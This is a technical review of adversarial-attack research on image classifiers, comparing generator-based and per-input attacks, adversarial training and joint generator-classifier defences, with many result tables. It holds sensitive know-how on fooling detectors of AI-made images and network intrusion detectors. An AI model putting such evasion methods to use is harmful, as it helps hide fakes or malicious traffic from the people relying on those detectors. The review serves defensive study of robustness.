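A generator's adversarial examples could plausibly transfer better than those from a per-input attack, which can exploit peculiarities of the surrogate's loss around one image that another model is unlikely to share. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found clear signs of this dependence on the surrogate in a benchmark of over a hundred transfer attacks. I-FGSM, the iterated form of FGSM, fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for single-step FGSM. On the other 12 models, however, I-FGSM's average success rate was only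 21.7%, compared with 28.7% for FGSM.

A generator has to fool the surrogate on thousands of images with one set of weights, so it can't rely much on the peculiarities of any one image. But it trains against only the surrogate, so if that model has a weakness that shows up on every image and that no other model shares, the generator will learn to exploit it.

### Training on paintings

The most striking evidence for generators comes from Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained generators against a frozen ImageNet classifier using paintings or comics, then attacked other ImageNet classifiers on photographs. No pixel could change by more than 16/255. The table lists the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

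| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM (per-input) | 47.1 | 46.4 | 38.7 |
| TI-DIM (per-input) | 75.2 | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.9 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. TI-DIM also resizes the image at random and smooths the gradient. Both methods are meant to stop the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

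The generator was trained with a different loss from AdvGAN's. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the classifier's scores for the altered image. Naseer and colleagues first subtract the scores for the original image, and call the resulting loss relativistic cross-entropy. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for dog and 2 for cat, and the altered version scores 6 and 5. Ordinary cross-entropy converts 6 and 5 into a probability of 0.73 for dog, for a loss of 0.31. The relativistic version converts the changes, −4 and +3, into a probability of about 0.001, for a loss of 7. Its gradient with respect to the dog score is almost four times as large, so the generator gets a stronger training signal while the classifier still labels the image correctly.

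In a test with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, the new loss raised success rates on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points. Naseer and colleagues think this is because the generator learns from a contrast that doesn't depend on the kind of image. That is possible, but the larger gradient could also explain the improvement.

The paintings result requires an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, so only the training images are unrelated to ImageNet. Transfer was much weaker when the surrogate was unrelated too. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on chest X-rays against a network that diagnoses pneumonia. With a bound of 10/255, the generator's perturbations changed ResNet-50's prediction on 22.0% of photographs, compared with 18.1% for random noise of the same size.

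Transfer also depended on which model the generator was trained against. At the same bound, a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16, an older and simpler network, 87.0% of the time, while one trained against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 only 47.9% of the time. A universal perturbation computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 more often, at 63.4%. A generator's theoretical advantage over a universal perturbation applies only to the model it was trained against.

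### Losses on the middle layers

AdvGAN and Naseer and colleagues' generator both train on the classifier's final scores. Later generators often train on its middle layers instead. A method called LTP, for example, trains the generator to maximise

```
‖ f_l(x) − f_l(x') ‖²
```

where f_l(x) is the list of values that layer l of the surrogate computes for image x. The final layer depends on how one model weighs the evidence for each class. The middle layers respond to textures, shapes and parts of objects, which separately trained networks may well detect in similar ways. Damage to these features could therefore carry over. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, calls this an intuition, but there is some evidence for it. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which perturbations that disturbed the middle layers more generally transferred better.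 Per-input attacks can use the same kind of loss, so it isn't an advantage specific to generators.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that LTP disturbs much less of the attacked layer than its loss suggests. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTP barely affected 424 of the layer's 512 neurons. The neurons it disturbed most all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image. The squared distance is large if a few neurons change a lot, so the generator can make it large without changing the rest. The attack then transfers only to the extent that other models also depend on circular textures.

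NAT gives each generator a single neuron to disturb. Nakka and Alahi trained 512 generators on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, ranked them by how well they fooled a held-out classifier, and trained the best 40 on the full set. They tested these on 41 ImageNet models with a bound of 10/255. The table lists the average percentage of images whose predicted class changed:

| Target models | Best earlier generator | NAT, one attempt | NAT, ten attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
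| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 convolutional | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

Only the one-attempt column is a fair comparison with the earlier generators. In the other two columns, each attempt uses a different generator, and an image counts as a success if any attempt works. An attacker would have to submit every version and find out which one worked. Even with one attempt, NAT is clearly better than the other generators. However, VGG-16 is convolutional, and three-quarters of the attacks on transformers failed.

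NAT also worked against classifiers for birds, aircraft and cars, which had been trained on different images and classes. With one attempt, NAT reduced their average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%, while LTP reduced it to 50.1%.

The 512 short training runs took 15 minutes each, 128 hours in total. If training time grows in proportion to the number of images, the 40 full runs would take about 320 hours more. An attacker who wanted only the best generator could skip most of the full runs but would still have to search for the right neuron.

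Nakka and Alahi compare NAT only with other generators, so their results don't show whether it transfers better than a per-input attack.

### Generators and per-input attacks in one benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same 1,000 images and 13 models, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. Four of the models were convolutional networks, four were transformers and five had defences. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, which is one of the 13. In the table, MEF and OPS are per-input attacks. MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, and OPS combines gradients over many random transformations and perturbations.

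| Attack | Type | Average success, all 13 models | Average success, four transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | Per-input | 27.7 | 12.3 |
| MIG | Per-input | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| MuMoDIG | Per-input | 65.2 | 64.6 |
| Naseer and colleagues' generator | Generator | 69.6 | 60.8 |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| MEF | Per-input | 77.5 | 81.6 |
| OPS | Per-input | 91.2 | 94.8 |

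The best generator easily beats the older per-input attacks but loses to the best per-input attack. LTP, which trains on a middle layer, does much better than GE-AdvGAN, which trains on the final output.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack directly, partly because attackers can combine them. The attacks may also have been trained on different surrogate models. GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 90.1% of the time and ResNet-50 only 68.1%, which suggests it was not trained against ResNet-50. The transformer column is less likely to include a model that an attack was trained on.

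Per-input attacks are still improving. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search the compressed representation inside a pretrained image autoencoder instead of the pixels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack averaged 89.9% success over nine models, including ResNet-50 itself. They argue that pixel searches find fine, noise-like patterns specific to one architecture, while the autoencoder produces smoother changes that also affect other architectures. The attack enforces its bound of 16/255 only through a penalty, so some changes may exceed it. It also needs 600 surrogate gradients per image, from 150 steps with four random transformations each. A generator could still be worth training for speed, even if its attacks transferred slightly less well.

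Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator so that the surrogate's outputs for altered images match its outputs for real images of the target class. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this method succeeded 29.9% of the time on average, while the best generator reached 46.8% and the best per-input attack 56.6%. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation reached 78.5% to 94.0%, but against undefended models with ten classes instead of 1,000. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer may therefore have more to gain from queries.

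### The opposite result on image detectors

Awad and colleagues found that Tricker transferred worse than MIG and MuMoDIG. They attacked each of four detectors of AI-made images and tested the results on the other three. They also compressed, blurred or resized the attacked images, as a website might after an upload. The table lists average recall in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

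| Attack on a different detector | No processing | JPEG compression | Blur | Half size | Double size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.4 | 55.1 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Tricker | 68.0 | 54.8 | 81.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| MIG | 45.8 | 46.4 | 77.8 | 49.5 | 45.0 |
| MuMoDIG | 51.1 | 45.8 | 80.2 | 55.9 | 53.9 |

Without processing, Tricker lowered recall by 22 points, MuMoDIG by 39 and MIG by 45. All three had lowered recall to under 2% on the detector they targeted.

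Tricker adds almost nothing to the effect of JPEG compression. Recall falls from 68.0% to 54.8% with the attack and compression together, and compression alone lowers it to 55.1%. Most of the drop from compression alone comes from GramNet, whose recall falls from 93.5% to 0.5%. Blur severely weakens all three attacks.

Processing also seems to weaken Tricker more than MIG or MuMoDIG on the detector Tricker trained against. After enlargement, that detector's recall was 13.9% for Tricker, 1.6% for MIG and 0.4% for MuMoDIG. Part of this difference arises because Tricker's 13.9% includes images from sources it hadn't trained on, whereas the 0.71% it achieved without processing doesn't. Tricker usually worked on new image sources but was sometimes weaker. Against D³, for example, recall on BigGAN images was 42.6% when Tricker had trained on other sources.

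The averages hide large differences between pairs of detectors. When Tricker trained against RINE, GramNet's recall fell to 6.20%. When it trained against GramNet, RINE's recall was 96.36%, about the same as with no attack. GramNet's sensitivity to compression suggests that almost any disturbance may fool it, which would explain why an attack built for RINE works on it too. A generator trained against GramNet may only need to learn how to disrupt one fragile signal, which RINE may not use.

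### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baselines. Naseer and colleagues compared their generator with per-input attacks from 2019 and earlier, while MuMoDIG dates from 2025. This can't explain all of it, because Naseer and colleagues' generator and LTP both beat MIG and MuMoDIG in Wang and colleagues' overall averages.

The targets are also very different. ImageNet classifiers usually learn from the same photographs and labels, so they are likely to develop similar features. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most transfer tests assume the attacker knows the target's training data and labels. Awad and colleagues' detectors were trained on different collections of fake images and rely on different signs of forgery. However, RINE and D³ share a pretrained network, CLIP, and MIG transferred well between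 them in both directions. These differences help explain why transfer is so uneven, but not why Tricker did worse than MIG, which was tested on the same detectors.

Tricker's loss is a more likely cause. It uses only the detector's final output, as does GE-AdvGAN, which was also weaker than MuMoDIG in the benchmark. Once an image comfortably fools the surrogate, Tricker can lower its loss mainly by making the image look more like the original. MIG and MuMoDIG keep changing the image, within a limit of 16/255, to raise the surrogate's loss. On RINE, the root-mean-square change in pixel values was 10.2 for MIG and only 3.6 for Tricker, on the 0-to-255 scale.

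Larger changes don't always explain better transfer, however. On GramNet, MIG changed pixels by 1.9 and Tricker by 6.4, but MIG still transferred better in Awad and colleagues' results for enlarged images, where processing alone has little effect. With GramNet as the surrogate, RINE's recall was 79.3% under MIG and 92.7% under Tricker.

Training data may also matter. Each Tricker was trained on 4,000 images from a single source, while Naseer and colleagues trained their generators on about 80,000 paintings or 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. If a generator's attack generalizes because training averages over many images, it should generalize less when the images are few and similar. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that generators often need extra training data, which per-input attacks don't need. Nobody has yet trained Tricker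 with a middle-layer loss, a fixed bound and a larger mixture of images, so it isn't clear which of these changes would help most.

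## Whether ordinary adversarial training stops generated attacks

Adversarial training with FGSM or PGD makes a classifier more robust to perturbations computed separately for each image. Whether it also stops attacks from a trained generator depends mostly on which model the generator was trained against and whether the generator's output must stay within a perturbation bound.

### Generators trained on the undefended model

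Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN against five undefended classifiers, then tried the altered images on versions of the same classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. They used three kinds. One trains on FGSM examples and another on PGD examples. The third, ensemble adversarial training, also adds FGSM examples computed on two other undefended networks. Each cell lists the success rates of FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AdvGAN, in that order and in percent:

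| Classifier | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST model A | 4.3 / 4.6 / 8.0 | 1.6 / 4.2 / 6.3 | 4.4 / 3.0 / 5.6 |
| MNIST model B | 6.0 / 4.5 / 7.2 | 2.7 / 3.2 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 3.0 / 6.6 |
| MNIST model C | 2.7 / 3.0 / 18.7 | 1.6 / 2.2 / 13.5 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 13.1 / 11.9 / 16.0 | 10.0 / 10.3 / 14.3 | 22.8 / 21.4 / 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 | 5.0 / 7.6 / 14.3 | 4.7 / 8.4 / 13.9 | 14.9 / 13.9 / 20.8 |

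All three kinds of training stop most of the attacks. AdvGAN succeeded at least 94.7% of the time on the undefended classifiers, but at most 29.5% of the time on the adversarially trained ones. It still beat the other two attacks in every case except the PGD-trained model B, where FGSM did better.

Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-whitebox, but the attacker doesn't know about the defence and never gets a gradient from the defended classifier. All three attacks are therefore transfer attacks on that classifier, with the undefended version as the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues chose this weaker attacker because they reasoned that an attack that still works under these conditions must be robust.

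FGSM and Carlini-Wagner are also weak baselines here. Xiao and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, so it stops once an image barely fools the undefended classifier, and such an image is unlikely to fool a different classifier. They didn't include PGD or any attack designed to transfer.

The choice of surrogate may matter as much as the choice of attack. In a black-box version of the test, AdvGAN was trained on a distilled copy of model B and then used against the defended versions of B. It succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for the generator trained on B itself. The copy had the architecture of model C, where AdvGAN also did best in the table. Perturbations learned on that architecture may transfer better.

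### How much of the success is ordinary error

Some of these successes may be mistakes that the classifiers would make without any attack. Xiao and colleagues don't give the defended classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, or explain whether an attack counted as successful only if the classifier assigned the image to a chosen class.

The CIFAR-10 error figures seem to include mistakes the classifier would make without an attack. PGD training appears to be the worst of the three defences, even against FGSM, which would be strange if the figures measured only the effect of the attack. Its larger loss of accuracy on unaltered images could explain this. In tests by Wang and Yu, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 91.6% without a defence, 87.2% after a form of ensemble training and 75.3% after PGD training.

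The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images. If the PGD-trained Wide ResNet in the table has a similar error rate, FGSM adds only about 2 points to it, Carlini-Wagner about 1 and AdvGAN about 8. The differences between attacks are more reliable than these estimates because the ordinary error is the same for all three. AdvGAN's success rate is higher than Carlini-Wagner's by about 7 points on the Wide ResNet and 8 on the ResNet-32, so at least that much of its success probably comes from the attack rather than ordinary error.

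On MNIST, ordinary error explains much less of AdvGAN's success. Wang and Yu's PGD-trained classifier misclassified 1.3% of unaltered digits. If model C had a similar error rate, those mistakes would account for most of FGSM's 1.6% success rate but only about a tenth of AdvGAN's 12.6%.

Wang and Yu report accuracy with and without the attack, which separates the attack's effect from the classifier's ordinary errors. They trained four generators against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, then tested them on a PGD-trained one. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 75.71% to between 74.56% and 75.52%, depending on the generator. The wide generator, the strongest of the four against the undefended classifier, lowered accuracy least, by 0.19 points. Counting every misclassified image as a success would have given it a success rate of 24.5%, nearly all of it ordinary error.

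This table lists the percentage points of accuracy that each attack removes in their experiments:

| Attack | Computed and tested on an undefended model | Computed on an undefended model, tested on a PGD-trained one | Computed and tested on a PGD-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise generator | 46.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Narrow generator | 60.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Wide generator | 85.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
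| Label generator | 80.4 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| PGD | 90.3 | 1.1 | 34.1 |

In the middle column, per-input attacks do no better than generators. The PGD-trained model seems to have largely stopped relying on whatever these attacks exploit in the undefended model.

It isn't clear why AdvGAN did better than this on CIFAR-10. The networks differ, and AdvGAN may have made several attempts per image or enforced the perturbation bound less strictly.

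### Generators trained on the defended model

An attacker who has access to the defended model can train a generator on that model instead. This helped little in Wang and Yu's experiments, as the last column of the table shows. The best generator removed 5.2 points of accuracy, while PGD removed 34.1. FGSM did worse than every generator on the undefended model but much better than all of them on the PGD-trained one.

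The gap in strength between the generator and PGD therefore seems much wider on a defended model. The wide generator did 95% as much damage as PGD on the undefended model and 12% as much on the PGD-trained one. A likely reason is that adversarial training removes the weaknesses that many images share, which are the easiest for a single set of weights to exploit. The remaining weaknesses differ more from image to image, so finding them takes a new search for each image.

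Poor training may explain some of the gap. The label generator, which can output only ten patterns, beat the wide generator, which takes the whole image as input. A well-trained wide generator should be able to recognise the class of most images and add the same patterns, so this one probably wasn't trained as well as it could have been. Wang and Yu suggest that the defended network is so robust that the generators can't learn much from it.

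The label generator's ten patterns also lowered the accuracy of a second PGD-trained model, which had different starting weights, by 5.6 points. PGD training therefore leaves a few small weaknesses that are common to a whole class of images and to separately trained models.

Generators don't always do badly here, since AdvGAN beat PGD on the hardened classifier in the MNIST challenge.

No generator can beat the ideal per-input attack under the same bound, so a classifier that is robust to that attack is also robust to every generator within the bound, including ones that nobody has trained yet. But a classifier that resists generators can still be vulnerable to per-input attacks. Wang and Yu's PGD-trained model has a robust accuracy of about 70% when tested only with generators, but PGD reduces it to 41%.

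### Images built from noise

A generator can also create an image from scratch instead of altering an existing one. There is then no original to measure a perturbation from, so the usual bound doesn't apply. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, compared the two kinds of adversarial example. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for x and o(x) the label a person would give it:

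```
bounded         x lies within ε of a real image x',  and  f(x') = o(x') = o(x) ≠ f(x)
unrestricted    o(x) ≠ f(x)
```

Under the second definition, any recognisable image that the classifier gets wrong, even through an ordinary mistake, is an unrestricted adversarial example. The attacker's task is to find such images on demand.

Song and colleagues began with an ordinary GAN whose generator g takes random noise z and a class y, and produces an image of that class. To make the target model f assign the image to a wrong class t, they searched for suitable noise by minimising

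```
−log f( t | g(z, y) )   +   λ₁ · (how far z strays from its random start)   +   λ₂ · [ −log c( y | g(z, y) ) ]
```

The first term rewards images that fool the target. The second keeps the search near its random starting point, because otherwise the search might produce the same image every time. The third rewards images that c, a separate classifier trained with the GAN, still places in class y.

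The search restarts for every image and needs the target's gradients each time, so this is a per-input attack and not a grey-box one, even though it uses a GAN.

They tested it on three adversarially trained classifiers: the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one for photographed house numbers (SVHN), and one that sorts celebrity photographs by gender (CelebA).

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success of a bounded attack | Success of the unrestricted attack |
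| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, as Song and colleagues point out. The bounded attacks were untargeted, while the unrestricted ones had to make the classifier predict a particular wrong class. The success rates also measure different things, because the unrestricted attack's rate depends on how many of the images people recognised as the intended class.

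### Why training within a bound gives no guarantee

PGD training reduces the worst loss within ε of each training image. On MNIST, where pixels are nearly all black or white, two drawings of the same digit almost always have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other. Their L-infinity distance is then close to 1, far more than the bound of ε = 0.3. A newly generated digit will therefore normally lie outside every region the training covered.

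This is also true of the ordinary test digits, and the hardened network classifies 98.4% of them correctly. It does so by generalising from the training set, which works well on average but doesn't guarantee correct answers in the worst case. A search like Song and colleagues' looks for the inputs where generalisation fails.

Certified defences can prove that no perturbation within a given bound will change the classifier's answer for a particular image, but they don't help outside that bound either. One such defence certified 94.2% of MNIST test images at a bound of 0.1, but people accepted 88.8% of the unrestricted images that fooled it. Song and colleagues don't regard the defence as broken, because its guarantee doesn't cover this kind of attack.

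Training with a larger bound also has limits. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the MNIST model with PGD at bounds from 0.1 to 1.0, but training failed above 0.3. Even a bound of 1 would include new digits only because it would include every possible image.

### AT-GAN

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, replaced the search with a trained generator, which makes the attack grey-box. They first train an ordinary GAN generator G. They then make a copy G' and continue training it against the target model f, minimising

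```
α · H( f(G'(z, y)), t )   +   β · ‖ G(z, y) + ρ − G'(z, y) ‖₂
```

H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the target assigns the image to the wrong class t. The second term keeps the copy's image close to the one that G makes from the same noise, apart from a small random disturbance ρ. After training, the copy turns each new noise vector into a new adversarial image in one forward pass.

They trained AT-GAN directly on PGD-trained MNIST classifiers and obtained these success rates, in percent:

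| PGD-trained classifier | FGSM | PGD | Song and colleagues' search | AT-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 4.0 | 5.9 | 40.4 | 91.4 |
| Model B | 9.2 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 95.6 |
| Model C | 4.7 | 9.6 | 31.5 | 90.0 |
| Model D | 49.8 | 81.1 | 18.1 | 99.7 |

Models A and C are the most informative because they resist PGD but still fail against AT-GAN at least 90% of the time. Model D is a poor test of the defence because PGD already defeats it within the bound.

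AT-GAN is much weaker when its attacks have to transfer to another model. A version trained on model A fooled the PGD-trained model C only 17.2% of the time, although PGD succeeded just 4.1% of the time. Song and colleagues' images also transferred poorly. Of the MNIST images that had fooled the hardened network and that people had accepted, an undefended network of the same design classified 95.1% correctly, and a PGD-trained ResNet 93.7%. The mistakes were mostly specific to the network under attack, so an attacker without access to that network would gain much less.

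### Disputed labels

A bounded attack changes an image so little that the altered image can safely keep the original's label. A generated image has no original from which to take a label. If the attacker requests a 4 and the classifier labels the image a 9, the classifier may be wrong, or the generator may have produced a 9.

The attack makes such cases more likely because it rewards any image for which the classifier's prediction differs from the requested class. The generator can cause this by changing what the image shows, just as the text generator without discriminators made film reviews negative by adding words like "bad".

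Song and colleagues asked five people to label each image, or to mark it as not looking like any class, and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the votes matched the true label, so the method is reliable. On images that fooled the two certified defences, people agreed with the intended label 86.6% and 88.8% of the time overall, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the time for the digit 1.

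Even accepted images can look artificial. People shown a real digit beside a generated one picked out the generated one about 77% of the time. They picked out PGD images 93% of the time when the perturbation bound was large enough for those images to fool the same certified defence as often as the generated ones did.

Wang, He and colleagues used the class they had given the generator as the true label, and don't report asking people to check it. They argue that AT-GAN's images are realistic because they stay close to those of the original GAN, and they offer a proof that the two distributions converge as the distance between the images shrinks to zero. But the proof doesn't establish how realistic the images are at the distance the attack requires. At a distance of zero, AT-GAN would be the original GAN and would have no special ability to fool the target.

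The missing human check would probably shrink AT-GAN's lead over PGD but not reverse it. If people rejected 15% of AT-GAN's images, about the share they rejected in Song and colleagues' test on the hardened MNIST network, its success rate on model A would fall from 91.4% to about 78%, still far above PGD's 5.9%.

### Detectors that adversarial training may not protect

Most of these results come from small images of digits or objects. Adversarial training can fail altogether on other tasks, including the detection of AI-made images, which is what Tricker attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, applied it to four detectors and found that training usually didn't converge. These are the accuracies on one of their two datasets, in percent, where guessing would give about 50:

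| Detector | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, PGD training | Under PGD attack, PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNNSpot | 99.9 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| UnivFD | 98.8 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| FreqNet | 95.8 | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| NPR | 95.7 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

A detector that calls every image real would also score 50%, so 50% accuracy under attack doesn't show robustness here. UnivFD kept more of its accuracy on unattacked images, and with two other forms of adversarial training it stayed above 95%. Under PGD, the accuracy of all three versions collapsed.

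The same kind of training did not collapse on a network that tells dogs from cats, so having only two classes isn't the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the detector's internal features stopped carrying information about whether an image was real, but this doesn't fully explain the failure. A plausible cause is that the signs of an AI-made image are often faint pixel patterns, which a perturbation of 8/255 can erase or imitate. A dog still looks like a dog after such a change, so the dog-cat classifier still has stable features to learn.

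The tests didn't include a trained generator like Tricker. But if adversarial training can't produce a working detector, it can't protect one from generated attacks.

Evidence from network security is less clear. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested detectors of malicious traffic on examples made by a GAN and by FGSM. An adversarially trained ensemble lost less recall to the GAN examples than the undefended detectors. But none of the undefended detectors was an ensemble, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. An undefended nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels traffic by comparing it with stored examples, had the best F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) on both sets of adversarial examples.

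A larger study, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), reports that an adversarially trained ensemble cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%. None of the study's eight attacks uses a GAN, and the ensemble had trained on examples from the same eight attacks, all computed on the same surrogate. The result is therefore good evidence that the ensemble resists attacks it has trained on, but an attack from a trained generator would be new to it.

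## Training a classifier and an attack generator together

A defender can also use a generator in place of FGSM or PGD in adversarial training. The generator then learns to fool the classifier while the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. Proponents claim that a generator can supply strong and varied attacks, that it adapts as the classifier changes, and that a classifier that resists it will also resist other attacks. There is good evidence that adapting helps. The claim about other attacks has held up least well, and in one experiment the finished classifier couldn't resist even a new generator of the same design as the one it had trained against.

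### One game for both networks

Wang and Yu trained generators against fixed classifiers only as a side experiment. Their main proposal was a defence in which both networks work on the same objective:

```
min over θ, max over φ of   sum of L( θ, x, y )  +  λ · sum of L( θ, x + ε·G(x), y )
```

θ is the classifier's weights and φ the generator's. The first sum is the loss on unaltered images and the second is the loss on altered ones. Wang and Yu set λ to 1, so both count equally. Because of the strength gap, the generator's attacks are easier for the classifier to resist than ideal per-input attacks would be.

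Both networks start from random weights and take turns training. The generator takes several gradient steps to raise the loss on a batch, and then the classifier takes one step to lower it. With equal numbers of steps, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could then settle at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although training it alone for more steps would have made it stronger.

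Taking turns can also make training zigzag. The classifier may lower the loss but end up where a small change to the generator raises it again. To discourage this, Wang and Yu add a penalty when they update the classifier:

```
F(θ, φ)  +  (γ/2) · ‖ gradient of F with respect to φ ‖²
```

F is the joint objective above, and γ is 0.01. Suppose two classifier updates both lower F to 1.0, but the generator's gradient has a norm of 2 after one and 20 after the other. The penalties are 0.02 and 2, so training should favor the first update, which leaves the generator less to gain. The penalty doesn't change the solutions of the game, because the gradient is zero at any point where neither network can improve by a small step.

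These are the accuracies under FGSM and ten-step PGD, in percent. The wide networks have ten times as many filters in each layer:

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.40 | 23.70 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70 | 95.46 | 92.92 |
| MNIST | Joint | 99.32 | 94.66 | 87.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.59 | 57.31 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 75.30 | 47.63 | 41.16 |
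| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 91.08 | 72.81 | 44.28 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | PGD | 83.50 | 67.92 | 60.15 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | Joint | 91.32 | 73.77 | 49.55 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | PGD | 66.68 | 45.54 | 38.36 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | Joint | 80.21 | 57.21 | 30.27 |

Joint training compares best with PGD training on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, where it is 3 points more accurate under PGD attack and almost 16 points more accurate on unaltered images. On the wide network, PGD training is more accurate by over 10 points under the same attack. Wang and Yu think a small network lacks the capacity to fit both unaltered images and PGD examples, which would explain why PGD training gains so much from the extra width.

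The 3-point lead also looks fragile. In a separate experiment, Wang and Yu jointly trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with four different generators. The classifier trained with the wide image generator, apparently the same design as in the table, kept only 33.38% accuracy under PGD, 11 points less than before. They don't explain the difference, but they suggest that step sizes and the number of updates matter more than the generator's architecture.

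In that experiment, joint training with a stronger generator did not make the classifier more robust. The wide generator had been far stronger than the noise generator against a fixed, undefended classifier, but the classifier trained with it had 33.38% accuracy under PGD, compared with 35.16% for the one trained with the noise generator. The best result, 37.70%, came from training with the generator that receives only the label.

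Adapting the adversarial examples to the classifier seems to matter. Wang and Yu trained other classifiers on a fixed set of adversarial examples computed on an undefended model. Under PGD, the accuracy of these classifiers was 0.00% on MNIST and 11.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.09% and 44.28% for joint training. But PGD also adapts its examples to the classifier, so the comparison is more evidence against fixed examples than for generators.

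### A new generator of the same design

After joint training, Wang and Yu froze the CIFAR-10 classifier and trained new generators against it. The wide generator cut the classifier's accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. The same design had lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by only 4 points.

The classifier trained against a generator was therefore much more vulnerable to generators than the classifier trained without one. The generator used in its training must have been much weaker than the strongest generator of the same design. The new generator also reduced the accuracy of an undefended network from 90.54% to 46.37%, although it had not been trained against that network. Joint training had apparently left the classifier with some of the weaknesses that ordinary networks share.

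Wang and Yu present their method mainly as a defence against transferred attacks, where it does better. They attacked each classifier with FGSM and PGD examples from three separately trained surrogates. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the most damaging of these six attacks left the jointly trained classifier with 66.74% accuracy and the PGD-trained one with 55.72%. On the wide network, the PGD-trained classifier was more accurate, with 68.82% compared with 62.71% for the jointly trained one.

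### Why beating the current attacker isn't enough

Suppose a defender can choose between three classifiers and an attacker between two generators, with these error rates:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier B | 85% | 2% | 85% |
| Classifier C | 10% | 15% | 15% |

A defender facing generator 1 picks defence A. The attacker switches to generator 2, the defender responds with B, and the attacker goes back to generator 1. This can continue forever without the defender picking C, because C is never the best response to the current generator. But C is the minimax defence, meaning it has the lowest error against the attacker's best reply.

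Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, found a similar cycle on MNIST. In each round they attacked the current classifier with FGSM, using a bound of 0.15 on the usual pixel scale, then retrained it on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered images. After one round, the classifier's error on the original FGSM examples fell from 98.3% to 1.5%, but its error on new FGSM examples computed on the retrained classifier was 89.2%. The second round reduced the error on those new examples to 1.7%, but the error on the original ones rose back to 84.1%. Even after 80 rounds, the classifier got 35.2% of the original examples wrong.

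Hamm and Mehra look for a minimax defence by training the classifier to minimise its predicted loss after the attacker's next gradient step. This adds a penalty on the attacker's gradient, in the same form as Wang and Yu's. A true minimax solution would guarantee the lowest possible worst-case loss against the chosen class of attacks, though not against attacks outside that class. For deep networks, the method finds only local solutions.

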